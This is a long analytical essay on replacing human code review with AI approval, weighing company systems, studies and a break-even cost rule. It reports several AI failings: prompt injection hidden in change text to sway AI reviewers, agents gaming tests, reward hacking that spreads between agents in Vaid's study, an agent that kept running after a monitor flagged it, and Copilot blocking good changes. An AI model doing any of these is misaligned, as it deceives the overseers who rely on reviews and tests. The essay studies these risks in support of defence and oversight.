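All the estimates so far count pull requests, or lines of code, because those are what companies record. Customers don't pay for either.

He and colleagues tried to find out whether the extra pull requests contained real work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers produced about 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, so the growth wasn't mostly routine maintenance. But the researchers sorted pull requests largely by their titles, which AI tools write in a more regular style than people do. They also couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, and they had no measure of what any of the code achieved. Over nine months, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

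Faros AI's records raise similar doubts. Developers completed 66.2% more "epics", which are large pieces of work such as a major feature and are closer to what a customer would notice. But the number of lines that teams deleted for each line they added rose by 861%. Teams may have been discarding AI-written code soon after accepting it, or clearing out old code they hadn't had time to replace. Faros AI concedes that it can't tell which from its data. In the tenth of its sample that tracks releases, teams released new versions about 11% less often.

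The data on incidents are even harder to interpret. Faros AI reports that incidents per merged pull request more than tripled, whereas the share of pull requests that were reverts at the unnamed company fell slightly. But the vendor also reports that monthly incidents rose by only 57.9% and merges per developer by 16.2%, which would imply a much smaller increase per pull request. The figures may come from different groups of companies. If incidents per pull request really did triple, some of the output that human review appears to prevent would have been repairs to earlier output.

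Some changes aren't worth making. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 26% of developers said they encountered pull requests that dealt with something unimportant or unnecessary at least half the time. More of them thought this had increased than thought it had decreased, though the difference was only marginally significant. If the payroll company can review only half of what its agents could write, it will presumably skip the least useful half, so it might lose far less than half the benefit.

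The loss depends on how well the company chooses which changes to review first. If every change has the same priority, an urgent security fix can wait behind a dozen reworded help pages, and delaying it may do more harm than all the help pages do good. A salesperson who has promised the payslip button by Friday will also see the delay differently from an engineer who is counting merges.

The age of the software also matters. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI coincided with a 44% rise in output in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. If the payroll software is fifteen years old, its agents may be adding much less output than the headline figures suggest. Human review would then hold back less extra output, at least until agents get better at working on old code.

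## What replaces the human reviewer where AI may approve changes?

Companies that let AI approve changes usually combine rules for which changes still need human review, AI reviewers that read the rest, automated tests, and a quick way to notice and undo mistakes. They have had to undo few AI-approved changes. This is encouraging evidence that few ordinary faults get through, but weaker evidence that customers' data is safe, because a leak can go unnoticed for months.

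### Sorting changes by file

Mirage Security has one of the simplest designs. It grades each change by the files it touches. A person must approve any change that touches a high-risk file, and an AI reviewer can approve the rest. Once a week, people check all the AI-approved merges.

An auditor can read a list of files, and a developer can't avoid it by describing a change as harmless. But whoever writes the list has to know which files are risky. If the payroll company lists the files that handle logins and bank details but forgets the one that holds its download pages, a change to the payslip button goes to the AI reviewer.

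The weekly check would give a person a chance to notice the missing permission check, but only after release. If merges are spread evenly through the week, a fault is live for an average of three and a half days before anyone looks at it. If people read the merged changes as closely as they would have read the pull requests, changes no longer wait for review, but reviewers spend just as long reading and can handle no more changes than before.

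Customer.io grades each change by complexity, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. The grade starts with how many lines, files and components the change touches, and rises if it affects something sensitive, such as encryption or permissions. Good tests and a rollback plan increase confidence in the change, but they can't lower its grade.

### Teams of AI reviewers

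Intercom, which sells customer service software, splits each review into separate jobs. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, one AI reviewer judges whether the description explains the problem, another checks that the code matches the description, and others look for safety problems, faulty logic and known bad patterns. The system also traces how a change affects the rest of the program. In a test on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line wording change. Engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

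Intercom's system does not approve large or complex changes, so developers have to split them up. Any engineer can ask for a human reviewer, and the engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live and remains accountable for it. In April 2026, over 93% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases were agent-driven, and AI was approving over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer.

Intercom labels every AI approval and records the review comments, decision, test results and merge. Before expanding the system, it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its records met the requirements of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and HIPAA, among others. This is Intercom's account, not Schellman's, but it suggests that at least one audit firm doesn't reject AI approval on principle.

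Rewind, which backs up companies' cloud data, adapted its system from Intercom's. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes more than a dozen AI reviewers, some of which look for dangers specific to Rewind, such as one customer's data leaking to another. The AI reviewers only report problems, each with a severity and a confidence score. A short program with fixed rules decides whether the change can go ahead without human approval, so Rewind can show an auditor which rule allowed it. For each repository, people have listed the files that always need human approval, including those that deal with logins, permissions, encryption and the approval rules themselves.

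North also disagrees with Intercom about limiting the size of changes. A twelve-line database change can lock a huge table and take the product down, while thousands of lines of automatically generated code may be harmless. Rewind therefore grades a change by what the reviewers find, and sets a size limit only at about 10,000 lines, beyond which it thinks no reviewer can keep the change in mind. The payslip button supports North's view, because a few dozen lines were enough to expose salaries. Intercom's limit is still useful because small changes are easier to undo.

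Rewind requires a person to merge any change that a bot or agent submitted, and North counts this as separation of duties. But he doesn't say that this person must be someone other than the developer who prompted the agent. If the same developer can prompt the agent and merge its change, that developer can still alter the live system with only an AI's approval.

Rewind's compliance lead joined the project at the start. The company wrote a document that matches each audit requirement to the part of the system that meets it and the evidence an auditor can request. It also assessed thirteen ways the system could fail, including an unnoticed decline in the AI's judgement after a model upgrade. Engineers rate the AI's comments, and a manager reads a weekly summary and decides what to adjust. If Rewind tells the AI to stop raising some type of problem, that instruction expires after 90 days unless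 somebody justifies it again. Otherwise, an instruction prompted by a few weeks of false alarms could permanently stop the AI from reporting a real danger.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's AI team replaces human code review with testing rather than with an AI reviewer. The team's founder describes the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026).

At StrongDM, people specify what the software should do, and coding agents write it. The team soon found that tests alone were not enough, because an agent that can see a test can rewrite it or write code that does nothing except pass it. So the team writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares this in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) to hiring outside testers who don't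 show the programmers their tests.

Simulated users then work through the scenarios, and an AI judges what fraction of the attempts would have satisfied a real user. McCarthy calls this fraction "satisfaction". The agents keep revising the code until the results are good enough.

StrongDM's product must work with other companies' services, such as Slack and the login service Okta. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would hit their usage limits and might look like an attack, so the team had agents build imitations of six services, partly from their public documentation. The team can now also test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real services.

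A hidden scenario in which the manager of team 41 tries to download team 42's payslips could catch the fault in the payslip button more reliably than most human reviewers would. But if nobody thinks of that scenario, no reviewer gets a later chance to spot the fault in the code. An average is also a poor measure for access rules. A feature that satisfies 99.9% of users may be excellent, but not if it shows the remaining 0.1% somebody else's salary. And an imitation service can be wrong in the same way as the code under test, since agents built both.

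Willison was surprised to find this method behind security software that manages people's permissions across several services. He also had doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve, and Willison puts that amount at about $20,000 a month per engineer. McCarthy gives no figures for faults, reverts or leaks, so readers can't tell whether the software is more or less safe than reviewed code.

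### Results the companies report

Intercom, Rewind, Meta and the web-hosting company Vercel have published figures on the changes their systems approved. Vercel's figures are in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

| Company | Changes that AI approved | Reverts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | A pilot of over 100 | None |
| Rewind | About 40% of pull requests, over two weeks | None |
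| Vercel | 671 low-risk changes | None |
| Meta | Over 331,000 that its system merged | A third of the rate for other changes |

In Intercom's pilot, approval was 6 to 16 times faster at the 75th percentile, the time within which three-quarters of changes were approved. The pilot's lack of reverts proves little, because at the revert rate Intercom reports for AI-written backend code (code that runs on its servers), a hundred changes would produce no reverts nearly 60% of the time.

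Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its releases doubled. This happened during a nine-month drive to double the productivity of its whole development organisation. The figure shows that a company can release much more code without more downtime, but AI approval was only one part of the drive and may not have caused the improvement.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend code, which runs in the user's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents these figures as evidence that its automated approval holds code to at least as high a standard as human reviewers did.

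But the figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. If agents wrote 93% of pull requests and AI approved only 19%, people must have approved at least about four-fifths of the agents' changes. The low revert rate may therefore be due more to human reviewers than to the AI reviewer. The few changes people still write by hand are also likely to be unusual. They may include urgent repairs, risky redesigns and problems an agent failed to solve, which would all raise the human revert rate. Intercom doesn't adjust the rates for the size or risk of the changes.

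Revert rates also exclude faults that nobody has noticed. An AI-written change that exposed salaries for a year would count as a success in these figures until someone discovered the exposure.

Vercel offers a fairer comparison, because the reviewed and unreviewed changes were all low-risk. An AI model labels each change to Vercel's largest repository as high or low risk, and must quote lines from the change before answering. Only high-risk changes need a person's approval, but engineers can still ask for a review of low-risk ones. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

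If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about one time in five, so this isn't evidence that skipping review is safer. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones they were less sure about. Still, the trial gives no sign that human review was preventing reverts of low-risk changes. Before the trial, people had approved over half of the repository's pull requests without a comment.

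The trial's best result was for high-risk changes. Large ones got their first human review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. With fewer harmless changes to read, reviewers seem to have looked harder at the dangerous ones. However, the one change that caused an incident during the trial was a high-risk change that a person had approved.

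Vercel's sorting also misses some risky changes. The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data integrity changes as high risk, so it labels about one in thirteen as low risk. Approval then depends only on the label, which is a judgement of how much harm the change could do, not whether the code is correct.

Meta's system, RADAR, has run at a far larger scale. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. To qualify, a change has to pass fixed rules and score well on a model that predicts incidents. An AI reviewer must also find no sign of risk and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Agents that follow a set recipe also need 60 days without an incident on that recipe. After approval, an agent's change waits before it merges so that a person can reject it.

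RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause incidents, so they would probably have caused few incidents no matter who approved them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and incidents misses some kinds of harm. Meta, the company with the most experience of AI approval, also keeps code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial controls out of the system, so people still review its most heavily audited code.

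North reports that when people also reviewed a change Rewind's AI had approved, they agreed about 99% of the time. But at Vercel, people requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, so a program that approved all of them would have scored about as well. Rewind's figures cover only two weeks, and the AI's verdicts had no effect in the first week. Many of the approved changes were routine updates to the version number of an internal library.

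### How good are AI reviewers?

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent study, covering 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

However, AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions. Multiplying suggestions by adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. In these projects, which all used AI review heavily, AI reviewers prompted about as many corrections as human reviewers, but developers had to sort through far more bad advice to find them.

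Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI had probably found a real problem. Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements, while 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it.

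*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' pull requests by who commented on them. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. In a sample of abandoned pull requests, most of the automated comments were noise. The researchers conclude that AI should assist human reviewers rather than replace them, but the difference in merge rates is poor evidence for this. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a change they want, so a lack of human comments may mean that nobody cared about the change.

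Both studies also cover older tools and mainly measure unhelpful comments. Those waste developers' time, but the danger in automatic approval is a fault that the AI doesn't mention.

Tests with planted errors directly measure how many errors reviewers find. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors planted in code and documents. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. In the 2022 experiment, roughly half of the human reviewers looking for security flaws found any given flaw. The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but neither result would justify relying on a single reviewer for salary data.

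Among AI review systems whose operators have described their weaknesses, Cloudflare's is one of the largest. The company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers a month in which the system carried out 131,246 reviews, typically in under four minutes and at an average cost of $1.19. Engineers overrode it on only 0.6% of changes, perhaps partly because it leans towards approval and lets through a change with a single warning.

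Cloudflare says the system isn't a replacement for human review with today's models. Its AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change fits the overall design, whether it will break other systems, and whether it contains faults that appear only when events happen in a certain order. The payslip button could raise a version of the first problem, because the reason a manager may see one team's payslips and not another's might not be recorded in any file the AI reads.

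### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same problem both times. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests on GitHub that had received an AI review, and in about 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. The study looked only at AI reviewers, so people may have reviewed some of these pull requests too.

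*When Does a Second Model Help?* gives some support to using a different model as the reviewer. But in that paper, reviews by weaker models from another maker were no better than a second review by the same model.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the choice of reviewer could do harm. They gave two agents 116 programming puzzles. One agent wrote a solution, then either the same agent or the other inspected it and produced a final version without running the code.

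| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, while GPT-5.5 made Claude's worse. GPT-5.5 also improved its own work a good deal, so a second look by the same model can help. In this test, the reviewer's ability mattered more than its independence. But puzzles differ from production code, and a reviewer that can only approve or reject changes can't break working code the way GPT-5.5 did here. It could still delay good changes by rejecting them.

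Companies have tried mixing models. Cloudflare uses models from several makers, and falls back on an older model from the same family if one is unavailable. Rewind tried requiring a second opinion from GitHub Copilot, but Copilot often blocked good changes just by reporting that it couldn't review them. Rewind now treats Copilot's comments only as advice.

Having a different model review the code also doesn't supply information that both models lack. If the payroll company hasn't written down who may see which payslips, Claude and GPT may both accept the button, as might a human reviewer who is new to the team. Writing the rule into the reviewer's instructions would probably help more than adding another reviewer.

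### Misleading text and copied cheating

The text of a change may include an attempt to influence an AI reviewer's verdict. A code comment or a sentence in the description could be worded as an instruction to the reviewer, and it could be hidden in characters that a model can read but people can't see. A model may follow an instruction that a human reviewer would find absurd.

Vercel removes invisible characters before its model reads a change, limits the model to two answers, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It also keeps some files under human control whatever the model concludes. Vercel doesn't consider these measures complete protection, and cites research in which attackers defeated twelve published defences 71–100% of the time.

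Vercel seems too relaxed about the consequences. It describes the worst case as one low-risk change getting approved, but an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk. The rule about protected files is therefore the most important defence, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Companies with private code face fewer attackers, since only their own staff and agents can submit changes. But they still face dishonest employees and intruders using employees' accounts, the people segregation of duties is meant to stop.

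Agents may also learn to cheat from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone did so. Among agents that saw a teammate's forbidden code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

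Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though nearly all of those cheats were marked as rejected. Catching cheating doesn't necessarily discourage it, so the company has to keep catching it.

This makes a wrong approval more harmful for a company that lets AI approve changes. If an agent gets a shortcut past the payroll company's tests and the AI reviewer accepts it, other agents can find the shortcut in the main code and take it as permission. A person's careless approval could do the same damage, because the agents were responding to the word "accepted" regardless of who had accepted the change.

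Vaid also found that warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater in view and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent warned about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted. The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company could also keep rejected code where other agents can't read it and repair faulty tests promptly. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads once it starts, not how often it starts in real companies.

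### What is known about the AI companies themselves

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, rely on coding agents more than almost anyone. Apart from Meta, they have published little about who reviews the agents' code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects what is public. It is by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

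People at Anthropic and OpenAI look at less than 0.01% of what their agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possible misbehaviour, and people read about 50 of them.

The figure of less than 0.01% is for transcripts, so it doesn't show how much of the code people at these companies review. A transcript records everything an agent did while working, including its searches, failed attempts and commands, and the monitors check it for signs that the agent is doing something it shouldn't. A pull request contains only the finished change. A company could have a person approve every pull request and still have people read hardly any transcripts.

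Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the share of merged changes that a person approves, let alone reads. People still reviewed most merged pull requests in the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, including some from AI developers, but private code may be reviewed differently. Pistillo and colleagues, however, quote an admission from the industry that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

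Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting bad behaviour in records of agents' work. Nobody has published a similar test of the people meant to catch what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose one. Like Randall's idea of planting faulty changes, it would count how many flaws got past both the AI and the human reviewers. A software company could use the same test to compare its human reviewers with the AI that might replace them.

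A problem can also continue long after it is noticed. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A company that relies on checks after the merge needs someone with the authority to undo a change, and needs to know how long undoing it takes.

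## When is a human review worth the delay?

A human review is worth the delay if the harm it is likely to prevent, plus the cost of breaking any promise to review, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the wait. With plausible numbers, reviewing a change to the login system is worth several times what it costs, while reviewing a change of wording costs hundreds of times what it saves. However, the login review may not be worth the delay if the reviewer is overloaded, and the wording review may be worth it if a strict contract requires review.

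### A break-even rule

Review pays when p × d × L + K is greater than C, where:

- p is the chance that the change contains a serious flaw that the other checks missed
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the flaw
- L is the loss the flaw would cause
- K is the expected cost of omitting a control that the company has promised
- C is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay

The numbers in this table are invented, and C is $100 in every row.

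| Change | p | d | L | K | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | $50,000 | $0 | $0.15 |
| New login code | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | $2 million | $0 | $600 |
| New login code, overloaded reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | $2 million | $0 | $60 |
| New wording, human review promised | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | $50,000 | $200 | $200.15 |

Reviewing the login code is worth $600 if the reviewer has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. If a long queue cuts that chance to 3%, the review is worth $60, which is less than it costs. Both chances are realistic, since reviewers in the 2022 experiment found planted flaws from 3% to 68% of the time.

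The company should still review login code. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes affect logins and the other 95 only change wording. If reviewers read all 100 and have a 3% chance of catching each flaw, they prevent about $300 of expected losses. If they read only the 5 login changes and their detection rate rises back to 30%, they prevent $3,000 with a twentieth of the reviews. The return to 30% is an assumption, although Vercel's reviewers did raise more security concerns once they had fewer harmless changes to read.

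In the last row, skipping review on 500 wording changes a year creates a 10% risk of losing a customer worth $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000, or $200 per change, so K is $200. The promise makes it worth reviewing changes that almost never contain a serious flaw. If the company rewrote the promise, K would fall to about zero and the reviews would no longer be worth the delay. The promise also gives the company a reason to approve changes unread, because a ten-second silent approval avoids the same $200 loss as a careful review.

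*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for checking data that software has read from documents. Review has the lower expected loss when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that an item is correct, r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, and c is the cost of review. Since 1 − q is p, and r is p × (1 − d), the condition rearranges to p × d × L > c. The paper concludes that a single confidence threshold doesn't suit items whose errors have different consequences. It also notes that reviewers can introduce errors, which neither formula counts separately.

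The rule is easier to use if the company works out the value of p at which review breaks even. With K at zero, that value is C / (d × L), which is 1 in 6,000 for the login code and 1 in 150 for the wording. A manager who can't estimate p exactly may still be confident that it is above or below those figures.

### What does a review cost?

A reasonable estimate of what a human review costs an American company is $100, before counting the delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median pay of US software developers at $135,980 a year in May 2025, or about $65 an hour. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an estimate that Google's developers spent 3.2 hours a week on review. They typically reviewed four changes a week, so each took about 48 minutes, or $52 at the median wage. Benefits and the code author's time would bring the total closer to $100.

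Other organisations may spend more time on review. The same paper reports 6.4 hours a week for open-source developers and 5.2 to 10 hours for projects at another company. Even at Google, review takes thousands of developer-years annually, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024). AI-written code may take longer to review, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a finding that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on it than on human-written code.

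The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent's pull request in open-source projects rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Projects reviewed more of these pull requests over the same period, although human-written ones also took longer to merge. For most changes, a three-hour wait costs almost nothing. When the change repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, the wait could cost the company far more than the reviewer's time, and it might do better to merge first and review afterwards.

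An AI review costs much less. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each. If the AI also had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the expected benefit of reviewing the wording change would be 15 cents, enough to justify a review at that price but not at Cloudflare's average of $1.19. Companies therefore have little reason to skip AI review, and p should usually mean the chance that a flaw remains after it.

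### How large is the loss?

Estimates of the cost of a security incident vary widely. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses American cyber insurance claims, while Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses publicly reported incidents. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had been breached.

| Source | Median loss | Average loss | Extreme losses |
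|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Withheld | Top 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | Top 5% above $32 million |
| IBM, 2025–2026 | – | $4.99 million | – |

For the United States alone, IBM's average is $11.5 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

Company size explains part of the variation in losses. Verizon's median is about $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. Verizon and Cyentia Institute describe their figures as conservative because the figures leave out losses such as reputational damage.

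The break-even rule depends on the average loss, not the median, because a few huge losses account for much of the total. In Cyentia Institute's data, the average is 23 times the median, so a company that used the median would undervalue review by the same factor. Verizon says its average is in the millions but doesn't publish the figure, partly to stop AI models from spreading it.

However, most of these incidents didn't start with a faulty code change. Many were ransomware attacks or email fraud. The closest category to the payslip button is Cyentia Institute's group for accidental disclosure and misuse by insiders, where the median loss has fallen to $6,900 but a tenth of losses exceed $1.6 million. Suppose the button has a 1% chance of still lacking its permission check after all the automated checks, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing. Review is then worth $21 if the leak costs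 $6,900 and $4,800 if it costs $1.6 million, and a company could defend either figure with the same source.

All these sources also count only incidents that happened, but many flaws do no damage because nobody finds them. If attackers exploit one in twenty serious login flaws before the company repairs them, a $2 million breach makes L only $100,000. Reviewing the login code is then worth $30 and no longer pays for itself. Nobody seems to have measured that fraction for private business software, and AI tools that find flaws are probably raising it.

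### The other unknowns

The value of p is uncertain because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is especially likely when the reviewer has no specification to check the code against. For example, if the agent's own check and the AI reviewer each miss 30% of flaws, 9% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but up to 30% do when they have the same blind spots. A company that assumed independence could therefore underestimate p by a factor of more than three.

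A company could ask an AI model to estimate p for each change, but it should leave the costs out of the prompt. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI reviewers with prompts that penalized one kind of error ten times as heavily as the other. Their decisions produced average losses of between 1.4 and 3.7 per item, while rejecting everything would have produced a loss of 1. Losses fell for all four when the researchers obtained the probabilities from a prompt with equal penalties and applied the tenfold penalty in ordinary code. The payroll company could likewise ask the model only how likely a flaw is, and have a short program do the multiplication.

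The best evidence on d comes from small experiments on volunteers, but there is a hint from real work at Meta. Adams and colleagues write in a footnote that experts examined all the production incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". They presumably mean that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of the incidents caused by changes that Meta's automated system had reviewed. If so, d was about zero for those incidents, but they came from changes that looked safe, and the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents.

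K may be the least studied variable, because no public data show how often a company loses a customer or a clean audit report because it skipped a review. A company can't quickly estimate p or d from its own records either, because serious faults are rare and, as Randall warns, hard to trace to a particular change.

### Faults that a revert can't undo

If the payroll company releases a page layout that hides the download button, customers complain and an engineer fixes the problem by reverting the change. If a change leaks salaries, reverting it can prevent further leaks but can't make the leaked salaries private again.

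L is therefore what the fault costs until someone reverts it, plus the loss that a revert can't undo. Suppose the broken layout costs $1,000 an hour, p is 1 in 100 and d is 0.3. If monitoring catches the fault within half an hour, L is $500 and review is worth $1.50. If nobody notices for three days, L is $72,000 and review is worth $216. Good monitoring can therefore replace human review for the layout change. For the payslip button, nearly all the loss is irreversible, so a quick revert saves much less.

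This is why Randall would sort changes by reversibility before anything else. For reversible changes, he prefers gradual releases, rehearsed reverts and close monitoring, which limit the harm from mistakes rather than how often they happen. He says these don't help with database migrations, changes that send messages to customers, or anything with compliance consequences. Payroll software has many such changes, because a fault can pay staff the wrong wages or email their payslips to strangers, and engineers can't undo those effects by reverting the code.

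A gradual release can still limit irreversible harm. If the company first offered the payslip button to one customer out of 200, far fewer salaries could leak. But somebody would have to test for the leak during the trial, because a missing permission check produces no error message and a manager who sees too much may not report it.

Reversible faults can still be expensive. In Verizon's data, the median loss from business interruption is around $90,000, and the worst 2.5% approach $5 million. A change that could take the whole product offline may be worth a human review even if the company can undo it.

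### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $200 million as equally bad because both are expected losses of $2,000, but the $200 million loss would bankrupt a payroll company with $20 million in revenue. In Cyentia Institute's data, the worst 5% of incidents cost more than the company's annual revenue. Verizon's figures are much lower, with the worst 2.5% of claims from small and medium-sized businesses exceeding 7% of revenue. Insurance payouts have limits, and severe incidents are more likely to become public, so the true risk is probably between the two. A company might reasonably pay for some reviews that fail the break-even test, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

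A company that counts only its own losses will also review too little. Verizon finds a median loss of about $141,000 among customers that file insurance claims after attackers compromise their service provider. If a customer with that loss pays the payroll company $10,000 a year, and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the customer bears about $131,000. Employees whose salaries leaked may bear further costs that no company records. Promised controls and legal penalties partly correct this by making the company pay for risks it would otherwise pass on.

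Reviewers also learn about the system from changes without flaws. Osmani uses the term "comprehension debt" for the problem created by merging code that nobody understands, which engineers face when they have to repair it in the middle of the night. Even Monperrus concedes that companies would need mentoring or pair programming to replace the informal conversations that review prompts. At Meta, Adams and colleagues judge that the time saved is currently worth the lost learning because the automated system handles unusually simple changes, but they expect that this could change as it handles more.

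Small changes can also add up to something that nobody would have approved as a whole. An agent could build the payslip button in four steps: a database query, a web address, a file format and a button. Each step might look harmless, and a rule applied to each one separately might send none of them to a person. Randall expects the code to lose its overall structure over thousands of changes, even if every change was defensible. He recommends making someone responsible for regular reviews of the whole system. He also runs agents whose only task is to tidy the system, and a person reviews their analysis before they change anything.

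Finally, the rule treats flaws as accidents. A dishonest developer would put a deliberate flaw in whichever type of change gets no human review, so p for that type would rise once people knew about the exemption.

### Review everything, review by risk or stop reviewing

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* would give agents much of the review work but have a person make the final decision on every merge. Its argument is based on accountability, and it cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The case for this position depends mainly on whether K is high for every change, or whether nobody can tell in advance which changes have high p and L. Even if a company couldn't tell changes to login code from changes to wording, reviewing every change at $100 each would pay only if at least one in six were to login code.

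It also needs d to stay reasonably high as volume grows. The paper describes how a reviewer who relies too much on AI might approve a change because of a confidently worded but misleading security report.

Supporters of risk-based review assume that a company can estimate p and L before anyone reads the code. Osmani would base the amount of human review on how much damage a change could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. For a developer working alone on a product with no users, L is close to zero, and he thinks it is defensible to let AI do almost all the reviewing. He warns that teams often keep those habits for months after customers arrive and L has risen.

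Adams and colleagues give some idea of how well software can predict p. They illustrate the aim of Meta's risk model with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. That would be good enough to direct reviewers' time, but the model would still miss 40% of the harmful changes. Review by risk also works only if K is low for the changes that skip review, so the company can't have promised to review everything.

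Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, also favours "a middle ground" between falling behind by not using AI and "blowing up businesses due to ill-judged deployments" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

Skrygan, the JetBrains chief executive, expects manual review to last two more years. He told Stokel-Walker that agents built on different models would then check each other's work. People would set the rules the software must follow, which he says can't be automated. To make this possible, he advises engineers to write down what they know about their systems. One JetBrains agent received contradictory instructions from two employees and stopped until they settled their disagreement.

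The forecast depends mostly on p falling. Monperrus makes the same argument: as agents catch more flaws, fewer remain for a person to find, while a human review costs as much as before. In the login example, p would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 6,000 before review cost more than it saved. It would have to fall further if L kept rising, and Verizon's median loss rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024. K would also have to fall, which would require customers and auditors to accept AI approval.

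| Position | p | d | L | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Hard to predict | Stays useful at high volume | Could be high for any change | High for every change |
| Review by risk | Predictable enough to sort changes | Improves when people review less | Predictable from what the change affects | Low for exempt changes |
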